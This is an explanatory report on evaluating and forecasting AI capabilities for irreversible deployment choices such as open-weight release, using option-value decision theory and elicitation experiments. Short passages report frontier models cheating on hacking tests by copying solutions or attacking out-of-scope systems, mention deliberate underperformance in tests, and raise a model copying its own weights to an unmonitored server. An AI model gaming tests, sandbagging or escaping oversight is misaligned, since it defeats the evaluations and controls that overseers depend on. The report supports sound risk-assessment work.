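# Measuring Current AI Capabilities and Forecasting Future Ones for Irreversible Deployment Decisions

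## What an irreversible deployment decision is, and the two kinds of evidence for it

A company that has finished training an AI model has to decide who may use it, and how. It can keep the model on its own servers and let people send requests over the internet, which is how the public uses ChatGPT or Claude, or it can publish the model as a set of files that anyone may download. The company can end server access whenever it likes, but it cannot recall files that people have already downloaded. Publication is therefore the clearest example of an irreversible deployment decision. A decision is irreversible in this sense if nobody can undo its effects, or if undoing them would cause far greater losses than waiting would have.

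Whoever makes the decision has two kinds of evidence. Tests measure fairly precisely what the model can do today. Forecasts predict what it and its competitors will be able to do over the coming years, which is closer to what the company needs to know but much harder to get right.

### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

The published files contain the model's *weights*. These are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that training adjusts and that determine the model's output for any input. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. If anyone can download the weights, the model is called *open-weight*. People often call such models "open source", but most developers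 keep back the training data and training code, so outsiders can run and alter the model but can't rebuild it from scratch.

Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take down a model's files, which stops many casual users but doesn't remove the copies that people have already stored at home or posted elsewhere. Licence terms don't help much either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points to allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it, and says that open weights come with "no undo button". Publishing a model also makes its faults harder to fix, because the company can only offer a corrected version and hope that people switch, whereas a company that hosts its model can fix it once for everybody.

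According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a company that hosts its model can still monitor use, limit requests, investigate abuse, close accounts, update the safeguards, or withdraw the model after launch. In 2026, after finding people using Claude in ways that could help someone develop biological weapons, Anthropic banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A company can do none of this to a downloaded copy. Whoever holds the copy can train it further on new examples (*fine-tuning*), remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, connect it to software that lets it act on its own, and pass the result on, all without the developer's knowledge.

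Not every open-weight model is dangerous. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes joint guidance in which Microsoft and NVIDIA stress that risk also depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it. Holding weights back also has drawbacks, since open weights let researchers study a model directly, let hospitals or firms run it without sharing their data, and let speakers of smaller languages adapt it. A model too weak to do serious harm can circulate forever without causing much trouble. The more a model's weights make possible, the more irreversibility matters, so the decision depends on evidence about capabilities.

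### Which steps can be undone

Publication is one of several steps a developer may take with a finished model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes access as a spectrum and puts the critical boundary where the public can download the weights. The table ranks the main steps from most to least reversible.

| Step | What the developer can still do | What it cannot take back |
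|---|---|---|
| Limited access for vetted users | Close the accounts of a known group and ask its members what they did | What those users learned or built |
| Public access through servers | Ban accounts, tighten filters, shut the service down | Harm already done, and answers that users have saved |
| Internal use to build the next model | Stop using the model and discard its work, where staff can still identify it | Code, data and research on which later models already rest |
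| Open-weight release | Offer a corrected version, ask hosting sites to remove the files | The model itself |

Even server access is only partly reversible. The company can stop future use, but it cannot undo harm already done, and some effects of the model's outputs last. For example, other developers can train their own models on a stronger model's answers, a technique called *distillation*, and Bengio and colleagues note that this can spread advanced capabilities even from closed models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on the testing practices of the Forum's members, which are large AI developers, says that reversibility helps mainly with risks that grow gradually. If a harm arrives suddenly and at full scale, the company has no time to prevent it by cutting off access.

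Internal use ranks as hard to reverse, even though only the company's own staff handle the model, because the model's work passes into its successor. If a company has used a model for months to write training code, generate training data and choose experiments, and then learns that the model was unreliable in some subtle way, it must either find every affected piece of work or abandon what it built on that work. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) raises a graver possibility: a powerful model with aims its developers did not intend could get around internal security and copy its own weights to an unmonitored server. The ranking assumes that the model is used heavily to develop its successor. A model that only corrects its developers' spelling belongs at the top of the table, and researchers disagree about how far internal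 use in general counts as an irreversible step.

The order of the steps matters because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide from the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI. This is the argument for *staged release*, in which a developer widens access in steps so that each step yields evidence before the next. Tse and colleagues give the example of Z.AI's own GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tried the model in controlled settings, broader access through servers followed, and Z.AI published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. However, people who use a model through a company's servers in the earlier stages do so with most of its safeguards in place, so their experience is a weak guide to what others will do once they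 can remove those safeguards.

All of this assumes that the company controls its own copy. Someone who steals the weights can do everything a downloader can, and the company cannot recall the stolen copy. Bengio and colleagues add that thieves would lack the reputational, legal and commercial reasons for restraint that companies have. They found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, but judged that current security may not hold against sophisticated attackers. A thief may well keep the copy private, so that fewer people get it than after a release. Even so, developers should treat a decision to keep a model on their servers as reversible only if their security can prevent theft.

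### What a test can show

A *capability* here means what a model can do when given suitable tools, instructions and computing power, whether or not it usually does it. A *capability evaluation* is a test of what an existing model can do under stated conditions. A *capability forecast* is an estimate of what a model, or models in general, will be able to do at a later date. Barnett and Thiergart distinguish the two on the grounds that testers can interact with an existing model directly but have to infer the abilities of future ones.

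An evaluation and a forecast for the same model can give very different numbers, as an invented example shows. Last week a company tested its new model on 50 exercises in breaking into computer systems built for practice. It gave the model a standard set of tools, stopped each attempt after a fixed amount of work, and counted six successes. That evaluation result will remain true whatever happens later. The company is now considering publishing the weights, which it expects people to use for three years. It wants to know how many of the 50 exercises the most skilled outside group will be able to solve with the model by the end of those three years. The answer might be six or 40, and neither would contradict the test. The company can reasonably start from last week's result, but it still has to estimate what that group will be able to do.

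Part of the difference comes from the conditions of the test. *Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through better prompts, tools, further training or more computing power. It includes the choice of *scaffold*, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in many steps. For example, a scaffold can run a command the model has written, return the result, and let the model try again. Elicitation also includes setting the *token budget*, the amount of text a model may read and write on one task before the test stops it (a token is a word or a piece of one). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares a tight budget to examining a human expert under severe time pressure, since a model that fails may only have run out of tokens. The difference between what a test showed and what the same model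 can do with better elicitation is the *elicitation gap*, and experiments have shown that it can be large. For this reason, *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, treats any claim about a model's ability that doesn't describe the elicitation as a claim about a test configuration.

Successes and failures therefore deserve different weight. A success shows that the model can solve that exercise. A failure means either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not manage to bring it out, and Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers have no principled way to tell which. In their view, evaluations can set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound.

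How much this matters depends on the step being considered. A company that runs its model on its own servers controls many of the conditions of use, including the tools it provides and the number of requests it allows, so a test of the finished product can come fairly close to real use. With open weights, the users control those conditions. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers assess an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced outsider could extract from it through fine-tuning, not by how it behaves at release. If a server-based model's weights are stolen, the thieves control the conditions too. Barnett and Thiergart point out that tests for misuse depend on the testers being better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities, and that attackers who have the weights are nearly as well placed as the testers to find them.

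Many developers use *capability thresholds* to turn test results into decisions. These are levels of ability at which the developer, or a law, requires stronger safeguards or a different decision. The Frontier Model Forum gives as an example the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers use evaluations to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold today, and forecasts to judge whether it will cross one while it is in circulation. A company that can withdraw its model may put off the forecast, but a company about to publish a model's weights has to make it before release. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers act as if an open-weight model had crossed a threshold at a lower level of tested ability than a hosted one.

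### What a forecast can be about

People who argue over a model's release often mean different things by a capability forecast. They may mean a forecast for that model after outsiders have improved it, for the developer's next model, or for models that others will build.

People can do more with a published model over time, even though its weights stay fixed. They find better prompts, write better scaffolds, fine-tune the model for narrow purposes, and buy more computing power as its price falls. They can also pair the model with a second one that is strong where the first is weak. The Frontier Model Forum observes that such techniques often improve quickly after a launch, making new abilities accessible within months, and suggests treating test results as valid for a limited time. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls such improvements "capability overhang" when they go well beyond what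 the first safety tests revealed. Because nobody has to give up a method that works, the most that skilled users can get out of a given set of weights stays level or rises, so a forecast of that model's abilities can hardly go down.

Forecasting the developer's next model matters most for internal use, where the present model helps to build it, and for deciding when the company should next stop and test. It matters less for deciding whether to publish the present model, unless the company routinely publishes every model and needs to know when doing so will become unsafe. Developers who try to forecast usually look for weaker abilities that they expect to appear before dangerous ones. They leave a *safety buffer*, a margin between the level that triggers action and the level they think dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart object that nothing guarantees this order. A warning ability may appear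 at the same time as the dangerous one, or so shortly before it that no test falls in between.

Forecasts about other developers' models matter because of *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. If anyone can already download an equally able model, publishing another adds little risk. But a comparison made on the day of release may not hold later. Holding back a model gains about four months if a competitor will publish something as good by then, and much more if no competitor will do so for three years. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) refines this by measuring the delay separately for each actor. A government with its own AI laboratory might hardly be delayed, while a small criminal group might have to wait until somebody else publishes. Marginal risk also has a known weakness as a guide to a series of releases, because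 each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next decision. Bengio and colleagues warn that increases which look acceptable one at a time can add up to a substantial rise in total risk.

The same news can move these forecasts in opposite directions. If someone invents a much better scaffold, a model published last year becomes more dangerous than its tests indicated, which is a reason not to have released it. But the scaffold probably improves everyone else's models too, so the old model may now add less to what people could do without it. A forecast that capabilities will rise quickly is therefore not, by itself, a reason for the company to publish or to wait.

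## How irreversibility changes the choice: decision theory

A company deciding whether to publish a model's weights could list the possible benefits and harms, multiply each by its probability, and publish if the total is positive. That total is the *expected value* of publishing, and the rule works well enough if the company can reverse its decision. If it can't, the rule leaves out the option of publishing next year, when the company would know more. In the 1970s, economists worked out how to value that option for decisions about forests and wild land, and several have since applied the reasoning to AI.

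### Option value

The basic model comes from *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974). *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates it in its simplest form. The owner of a piece of wild land can build on it now, or wait and decide later. Building is permanent. Nobody knows yet what the land will be worth built on or left wild, but everyone will know by the time of the later decision. An owner who has waited can then choose whichever option turns out better, while an owner who has already built can't change the decision.

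Cost-benefit analysts miss this advantage when they replace uncertain future benefits with their average. Fisher compares an owner who learns before choosing with one who has to choose without learning. The first can expect E[max(build, preserve)], the average of whichever choice turns out better. The second can expect max(E[build], E[preserve]), the better of the two averages. The first amount is never smaller than the second, and the difference is the *option value* of waiting: what an owner gains by keeping the choice open until more is known. Environmental economists often call it "quasi-option value". Even an owner who cares only about averages gains it.

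*Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) uses the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. It proves that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often. Dixit and Pindyck make a similar point about business in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). In an example Fisher takes from them, a firm can sink money into a factory whose product will sell for either more or less from next year on. Building now may have a positive expected return and still be a mistake, because a firm that waits a year can see the new price and build only if it has risen. Dixit and Pindyck compare this opportunity to invest to a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price.

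Waiting has option value only under certain conditions, which the OECD lists as uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Few people dispute that the effects of publishing a powerful model are uncertain, or that nobody can recall the weights. It is much less clear whether a decision maker would learn anything by waiting, and Fisher states that postponing has no benefit without learning.

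### Publishing now or waiting: an illustrative example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company can publish a model's weights now or one period later. Publication brings a benefit of 10 in the first period and 40 in the second. If the model is dangerous, publishing it in either period also causes harm of 500. The company thinks the model is dangerous with probability *p*, and if it waits, it will find out for certain before the second period. It could also start with a release that it can recall, such as access through its own servers, which brings the first-period benefit and limits the harm from a dangerous model to 20.

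| Choice | Result if safe | Result if dangerous | Expected value | At *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 50 | −450 | 50 − 500*p* | 25 |
| Wait, then publish only if safe | 40 | 0 | 40 − 40*p* | 38 |
| Recallable release, then publish only if safe | 50 | −10 | 50 − 60*p* | 47 |

Publishing now has a positive expected value as long as *p* is below 10%, but waiting has a higher one whenever *p* is above 10/460, or about 2.2%. Between those figures, publishing now would pass the ordinary cost-benefit test and still be the wrong choice. At 5%, for example, publishing now is worth 25 and waiting is worth 38.

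The 2.2% comes from the unequal losses caused by the two possible errors. Holding back a safe model for one period causes a loss of 10. Publishing a dangerous one causes a loss of 450 compared with waiting. The company should publish at once only if *p* is below the first loss divided by the sum of both, which is 10/(10 + 450). If the harm were 5,000, that limit would fall to 0.2%. If it were 60, the limit would be 50%. So a forecast that is good enough for one decision can be far too uncertain for another, even when the probability is the same. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly note that two decision makers who accept identical forecasts may reach different conclusions, because a government official and a venture capitalist may weigh security against innovation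 differently.

Option value has two meanings in this literature, and they give different numbers here. At *p* = 5%, a company that waited but learned nothing would publish in the second period anyway, for an expected value of 15. Learning raises that to 38, so the information is worth 23. The right to postpone is worth only 13, the difference between 38 and the 25 expected from publishing immediately, because a company that waits gives up the first period's benefit of 10. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes the two meanings. Arrow and Fisher's measure is the value of learning once the decision maker has chosen to wait, while Dixit and Pindyck's is the net value of waiting. Fisher's proof that they are equivalent holds only where the decision maker would wait even without expecting to learn. Anyone who cites the option value of withholding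 a model should say which one they mean, since only the net value subtracts the benefit lost by waiting.

The recallable release is the best option, at 47. It keeps the early benefit, and at *p* = 5% it would beat waiting even if the harm done before the recall were as high as 200. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) makes a similar comparison for firms considering whether to adopt AI. A firm that runs a pilot and a firm that waits can both still decide against full deployment, but only the firm that runs a pilot learns something specific to its own organisation.

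However, the figure of 47 depends on the hosted stage revealing whether open weights would be dangerous. If the company learned nothing from its hosted users about what others would do without the safeguards, the sequence would be worth at most 25, no better than publishing at once.

### Who learns, and how

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) is the best-known application to AI. Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster occurs, each sector that has switched may be unable to switch back. They assume the damage is proportional to the technology's quality, because a more capable system does more harm when misused. Each year without a disaster slightly lowers society's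 estimate of the chance that one will ever occur.

A sector should switch once the gain from using the new technology now exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it. That loss is the chance that a disaster arrives in the near future, times the chance of being unable to switch back, times everything the sector would then lose. If damages exceed benefits, adoption should start with the sectors where harm would be smallest, and typically go slowly at first and speed up later. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the initial probability of disaster is 20%, a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive if there is one, damages are one to five times a sector's output, and the chance of getting stuck is 50%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology's quality grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

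A better technology should spread more slowly if a disaster could do large damage. The potential damage grows with the technology's quality, and when growth is fast, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay gives up little of it. In sectors where a disaster would do less damage than the technology is worth, faster improvement means faster adoption.

The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations, and Acemoglu and Lensman warn that their conclusions depend on their modelling assumptions. Much of the delay comes from slow learning, since under their rule 20 years without a disaster lower its probability only from 20% to about 8%. They also assume that society learns at the same speed regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology, so nobody has to use it to find out whether it is dangerous.

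*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes that assumption. Gans calls Acemoglu and Lensman's version "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, where harms are discovered only through real use and more use makes them easier to detect. If adoption is reversible, learning by doing favours adopting quickly, sometimes even when the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit. Suppose that, in each of two periods, full adoption brings a benefit of 1 and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 4. Without learning, a planner who weights the periods equally should adopt if the probability of harm is below 25%. If full adoption in the first period reveals whether the technology is harmful, the limit rises to 40%, because the planner can stop after one bad period. The table gives Gans's results for how the prospect of learning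 changes first-period adoption.

| How people discover harms | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Faster | Slower if the planner expects a net benefit, possibly faster if the planner expects net harm |
| In the laboratory, without use | No change | Slower if the planner expects a net benefit, no change if the planner expects net harm |

A pessimistic planner may adopt an irreversible technology faster when adoption offers a chance to learn about it. The planner would otherwise not adopt at all, but a small amount of adoption may be worth the risk because it could show that the technology is safe. Using the release of genetically modified organisms as an example, Charlier shows in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* that the usual argument for waiting can disappear in the extreme case where only an irreversible commitment brings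 new information.

Publishing weights falls somewhere between these cases. Some uses of a model probably won't be discovered until thousands of strangers have a copy. But a company can learn a lot without publishing, by paying skilled testers to remove the safeguards and fine-tune the model in private, and by watching what people do with comparable models already published. The more it can learn in these ways, the closer its situation is to the one Acemoglu and Lensman assume, and the stronger the case for waiting.

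*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) puts both kinds of learning in one model. Society learns as a technology grows and as time passes, and the scale of the technology can never go back down. When the regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or how much of the harm it takes into account, the policy with the best guaranteed result is an adaptive speed limit. This caps how far the technology may grow in each period, and the regulator revises the cap as evidence comes in. With hosted access, a company could go from 100 users to 10,000 and then to everyone. A speed limit is harder to apply to open weights because nobody can cap the number of copies after publication, so any limit has to apply before then.

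All of these models separate what is good for society from what is good for the company. Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. In the illustrative example, the company itself might suffer only 50 of the 500 in harm. Publishing now would then be worth 50 − 50*p* to it and waiting 40 − 40*p*, so it would never gain by waiting, however likely the danger.

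Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a tax on the expected harm generally won't correct this, because developers may be more optimistic than the rest of society and the regulator can't observe what they believe. They propose a two-stage rule in which the regulator either allows release or requires a trial with a limited group of users, then uses the trial results to decide between general release and withdrawal. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of a developer voluntarily doing something similar.

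### When waiting is the wrong choice

Whether waiting is better depends on the benefit lost during the delay. If the first-period benefit in the example were 30 instead of 10, waiting would be better than publishing only if *p* were above 30/460, or about 6.5%, so at *p* = 5% the company should publish now. A model that helps doctors in places with few specialists might have benefits that large. Patients who go without it this year can't get that year back, so some of the losses from waiting are irreversible too.

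Perfect learning is also an optimistic assumption. Suppose that, if the model is dangerous, the company has only some chance of discovering this during the wait, and that it publishes if it finds nothing. At *p* = 5%, waiting is worth 15 plus 23 times the chance of discovery. That chance has to be at least 43% for waiting to beat the 25 from publishing at once. A company that withholds its weights for a year but assigns nobody to study them may well fall short of that.

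Waiting can also help if people use the time to build defences. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that may slow down to do safety research but must not let a rival overtake it. The scenario rests on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not on measurements. The laboratory has to cut the monthly risk of catastrophe from its final model by a factor of about 57, or 5.8 halvings. If it puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the full reduction takes at least 17 of the 30 months that the deadline allows for all development. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, the laboratory couldn't meet both the safety limit and the deadline. Nobody has measured that productivity. Gan also notes that pausing development removes the danger of taking the next step but not the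 danger from models already in use.

Suppose a rival's release halves both the benefits and the harm that the company's own release would add. The limit on *p* is still 2.2% (5/230), but the company has less at stake whether or not it releases.

The timing of a competitor's release makes more difference. Suppose the company knows that a competitor will publish an equally capable model at the start of the second period, whatever the company does. Its own choice then affects only the first period. If one fifth of the harm would fall in that period, as one fifth of the benefit does, publishing early adds 10 − 100*p*, and waiting adds nothing. The limit goes back up to 10%, the figure from the ordinary cost-benefit test, because waiting no longer preserves any choice about what happens later. The conclusion therefore depends on a forecast of when the competitor will publish. If each of two companies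 publishes because it expects the other to, both may release a model that neither would have released alone.

### Where the probability comes from

The example took *p* as given. In practice the company has to estimate it from a test of the model today and a forecast of what outsiders will later get it to do. A second invented example shows how much each contributes to the estimate.

The company measures a dangerous ability on a scale where a model becomes dangerous at 80. Its model scores 60, with a standard error of 2 (the typical size of the random error in the measurement). The company forecasts that outsiders will add 12 points after release through better tools and further training, with a standard error of 10. The expected final score is therefore 72. If the two errors are independent, their combined standard error is √(2² + 10²), or about 10.2. The danger line is 8 points above the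 expected score, so if the errors also follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the chance of passing it is about 22%.

| Errors | Combined error | Chance of passing 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement 2, forecast 10 | 10.2 | 22% |
| Measurement 1, forecast 10 | 10.0 | 21% |
| Measurement 2, forecast 5 | 5.4 | 7% |

Making the test twice as precise hardly changes the chance of passing 80, and even a perfect test would leave it at 21%. Because the errors are squared before they are added, measurement error accounts for 4 parts in 104 of the uncertainty, and forecast error for the rest. Halving the forecast error cuts the chance to about 7%, which is still above the 2.2% limit from the first example. So if passing 80 meant harm of 500, and waiting would reveal whether outsiders could reach 80, the company should still wait. To get below 2.2% with the same expected gain, it would have to reduce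 the forecast error to about 3.4 points.

The table holds the forecast gain at 12 points, but real research would probably change that number too. A better study might conclude that outsiders will add 20 points, give or take 5, which would raise *p* to 50%. If 22% accurately reflects the company's current uncertainty, the company should expect *p* to still average 22% after the study. Better forecasting helps because it tends to move *p* from a middling value towards one that settles the decision.

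Measurement matters more when the model is exposed for a short time. Suppose a company wants to give vetted users a model for a week, and the model scores 78, again with a standard error of 2. The expected gain from users' improvements in that week is zero, with a standard error of half a point. The chance that the model is over the threshold of 80 is then about 17%. Halving the measurement error reduces this to 4%, while halving the forecast error leaves it at 16%. Precise testing is worthwhile here because the score is near the threshold and the main uncertainty is whether the model is already dangerous. If the company published the same model permanently, with the original forecast of 12 more points, the chance would be 84%, and no improvement in the test would make that acceptable.

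These assumptions may not hold. Large surprises may be more common than a bell curve allows. The errors may also be related, since testers who missed something in the model have left more for outsiders to find, but a correlation of 0.5 would raise the chance only from 22% to about 24%. Bias is a bigger problem. The standard error describes how much the score would vary if the same testers repeated the same test, and it doesn't include the elicitation gap. If the testers' methods missed 6 points of ability, and the forecast of 12 didn't already allow for this, the chance would be 42%. So it can be worth spending a lot on testing even when the standard error is small, but the company should spend it on finding abilities the testers' methods miss, not on repeating the same test.

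### How much evidence rules need

Governments face a version of the same choice when they decide whether to regulate releases. The *International AI Safety Report* calls it an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may impose measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may occur before they have it.

*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., 2025, *Science*) calls for policy based on scientific understanding rather than hype. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) responds to the wider movement for evidence-based rules. It agrees that evidence is indispensable but argues that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. It also notes that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation by demanding more evidence.

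The two papers agree on more than this suggests. Bommasani and colleagues also want policy to help produce evidence faster, for example through testing before release, more disclosure by companies, and legal protection for outside researchers. Casper and colleagues say regulation should first help people identify and study the risks. Both groups would probably accept a rule that made companies report their test results. They disagree more about rules that restrict what companies may do, such as a ban on publishing the weights of models above a certain level of ability.

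Because of option value, reporting requirements and publication bans need different standards of evidence. A reporting requirement imposes little burden, can be repealed, and produces information, so weak evidence of danger is enough to justify it. A ban on publication gives up benefits and may produce no information, so justifying it takes either a higher probability of harm or a larger harm. Some rules are also hard to repeal once agencies and companies have adapted to them, and irreversibility is then also a reason against early regulation.

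Those who prefer to wait can point to the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026 that the letter seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. That is some evidence about how fast people learn by doing, but weaker evidence that the letter was wrong at the time, because a 5% risk of harm leads to no harm 19 times out of 20.

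Those who prefer early action can answer that the evidence may never become firm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds a notable lack of stable scientific consensus and attributes it to the pace of technological change. If each generation of models makes studies of the last one obsolete, a government that waits for agreement could wait indefinitely. Postponing a rule on open weights also differs from waiting in Arrow and Fisher's sense. The government keeps its own options open, but companies continue to publish weights in the meantime, and no later rule can recall them.

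Sarma and colleagues argue that governments should write contingency plans for several AI futures now, without first settling how likely each one is, just as defence planners prepare for an attack before they agree on its probability. They say governments should also name in advance the observations that would make them reconsider, such as an AI system completing a software project of several weeks on its own.

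## Experiments on elicitation: how much test conditions change the result

Researchers can measure how far a test score falls short of a model's real ability by changing the test conditions while keeping the model the same. Sometimes the score barely changes, but in other cases a model that had solved one task in 20 went on to solve most of them.

### What successes and failures prove

Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests set only a lower bound on ability. They point out that a model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task can look safer than it is, because it may pick up the missing skills from material it reads while working on the task. A success is firmer evidence than a failure, because no method discovered later can overturn it.

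Somebody does have to check that the success was real. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave hacking exercises to five models from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. All five tried to cheat in some runs, between 7.8% and 14.1% of them, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. They searched the internet for solutions, for example, or attacked systems outside the exercise. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases. If testers count a copied answer as a success, the score overstates the model's ability. (A model that breaks into the wrong machine has still shown some hacking skill, just not the one the exercise was meant to measure.)

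Barnett and Thiergart add that even a genuine success may not carry over to other settings. A model that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly will probably do about as well on similar questions from the same set, but it could do better or worse at real attacks, which aren't drawn from that set.

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that gives an *upper* bound on how dangerous a model will be in a particular deployment. This is less opposed to Barnett and Thiergart's position than it seems, because they are talking about everything a model could ever do, whereas Redwood is talking about what particular people will get out of it in a particular setting. Barnett and Thiergart also accept that a test for misuse only has to find abilities that humans can bring out.

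Redwood's kind of bound, like Barnett and Thiergart's tests for misuse, requires testers who are better at elicitation than the people they stand in for. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, which would probably be larger and more skilled than all the lone terrorists who might try to misuse the model. The bound also holds only while the conditions of use stay fixed, so the developer must rerun the tests when scaffolds or training methods improve. Rerunning them is useful only if the developer can still act on the results. If the model might be deliberately underperforming, the testers also have to train it on the task with a signal that penalises poor performance.

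A company that hosts its model can meet the first two conditions against weak attackers, at least for a while. If it releases the weights, it probably can't meet either condition, because its testers would have to stand in for what Redwood calls "the entirety of the ML research community", whose methods keep improving.

### Further training and better scaffolds

In March 2024, METR, a testing organisation formerly called ARC Evals, made one of the first attempts to measure the elicitation gap. It used 195 fairly easy tasks, such as repairing a server, building a simple web service or answering a research question, and allowed 500,000 tokens for each. METR tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 with the same basic scaffold. The raw version solved 5% of the tasks, while the version released in June 2023, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and use tools, solved 30%.

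METR then tried to raise the score by adding tools, improving the prompts, and training a second model to choose the best of eight possible actions at every step. The score rose to 38%, but this figure and the previous one each had a margin of error of about six points, and the gain was not statistically significant. METR took this as tentative evidence that it's hard to greatly increase the ability of a model that its developer has already trained well for this kind of work.

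However, METR had limited means of finding out, because it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, without direct access to the weights. It also left out obvious techniques, such as training the model on human demonstrations. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the first gap, from 5% to 30%, may be overstated. Two publicly available agents that it ran for comparison did worse than its own basic scaffold with the same model, which suggests testers can easily lower a score by accident.

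In the CyberSecEval 2 test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, which are memory errors where a program writes past the space reserved for its data. Barnett and Thiergart report that with a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

The two results are compatible. METR used general improvements and averaged the gain over mixed tasks, while the Naptime result concerns one narrow skill. The average gain over 12 kinds of task can be small even if performance on one of them jumps, and an attacker may need only one. METR's small gain is therefore weak reassurance about any particular dangerous ability.

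Unlike the previous two experiments, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared several scaffolds across current models, using five from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. GAIA is a set of questions that require a model to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. Starace used 139 of them, at two levels of difficulty, and planned three attempts for each combination of question, model and scaffold. In the simplest scaffold, the model alternated between thinking and acting. The second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress, with the same model in all three roles. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan and then carried it out.

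The largest difference was for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, whose accuracy on the harder questions was 28 percentage points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the difference was only 6 points. The 28-point figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault. If those runs count as failures, the difference for Opus is 14 points, and it is close to 14 when the comparison covers only questions that every model and scaffold could complete. So 28 is probably at the top of the plausible range. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which may explain some of the difference.

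Barnett and Thiergart thought future models might depend less on scaffolds, but were very uncertain. Starace predicted the same before running the experiment, but the prediction was wrong. Among Anthropic's models, the most capable one gained the most from the structured scaffolds on the harder questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with the plan-first scaffold was the most accurate combination on the harder questions and also the cheapest.

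Programming tests show gaps of a similar size. Starace cites a 2025 forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on a software benchmark with little elicitation effort and 62.2% with a lot.

### Larger token budgets

Testers can also keep the scaffold the same and let the model work for longer. McFadyen and colleagues, all at AISI, ran the most thorough study of this so far. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). Each model tried each task ten times. They also used AISI's existing results for two sets of hacking tasks, bringing the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks.

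McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold throughout the main experiment and raised the token budget above its usual level, often by a factor of ten or more. When an attempt grew too long for the model's context window, the scaffold replaced the older parts with a summary so the model could continue. The model could also reconsider and resubmit its answer up to 999 times, but had to stop if it gave equivalent answers three times in a row. The table shows how much the average score rose from the usual budget to the larger one.

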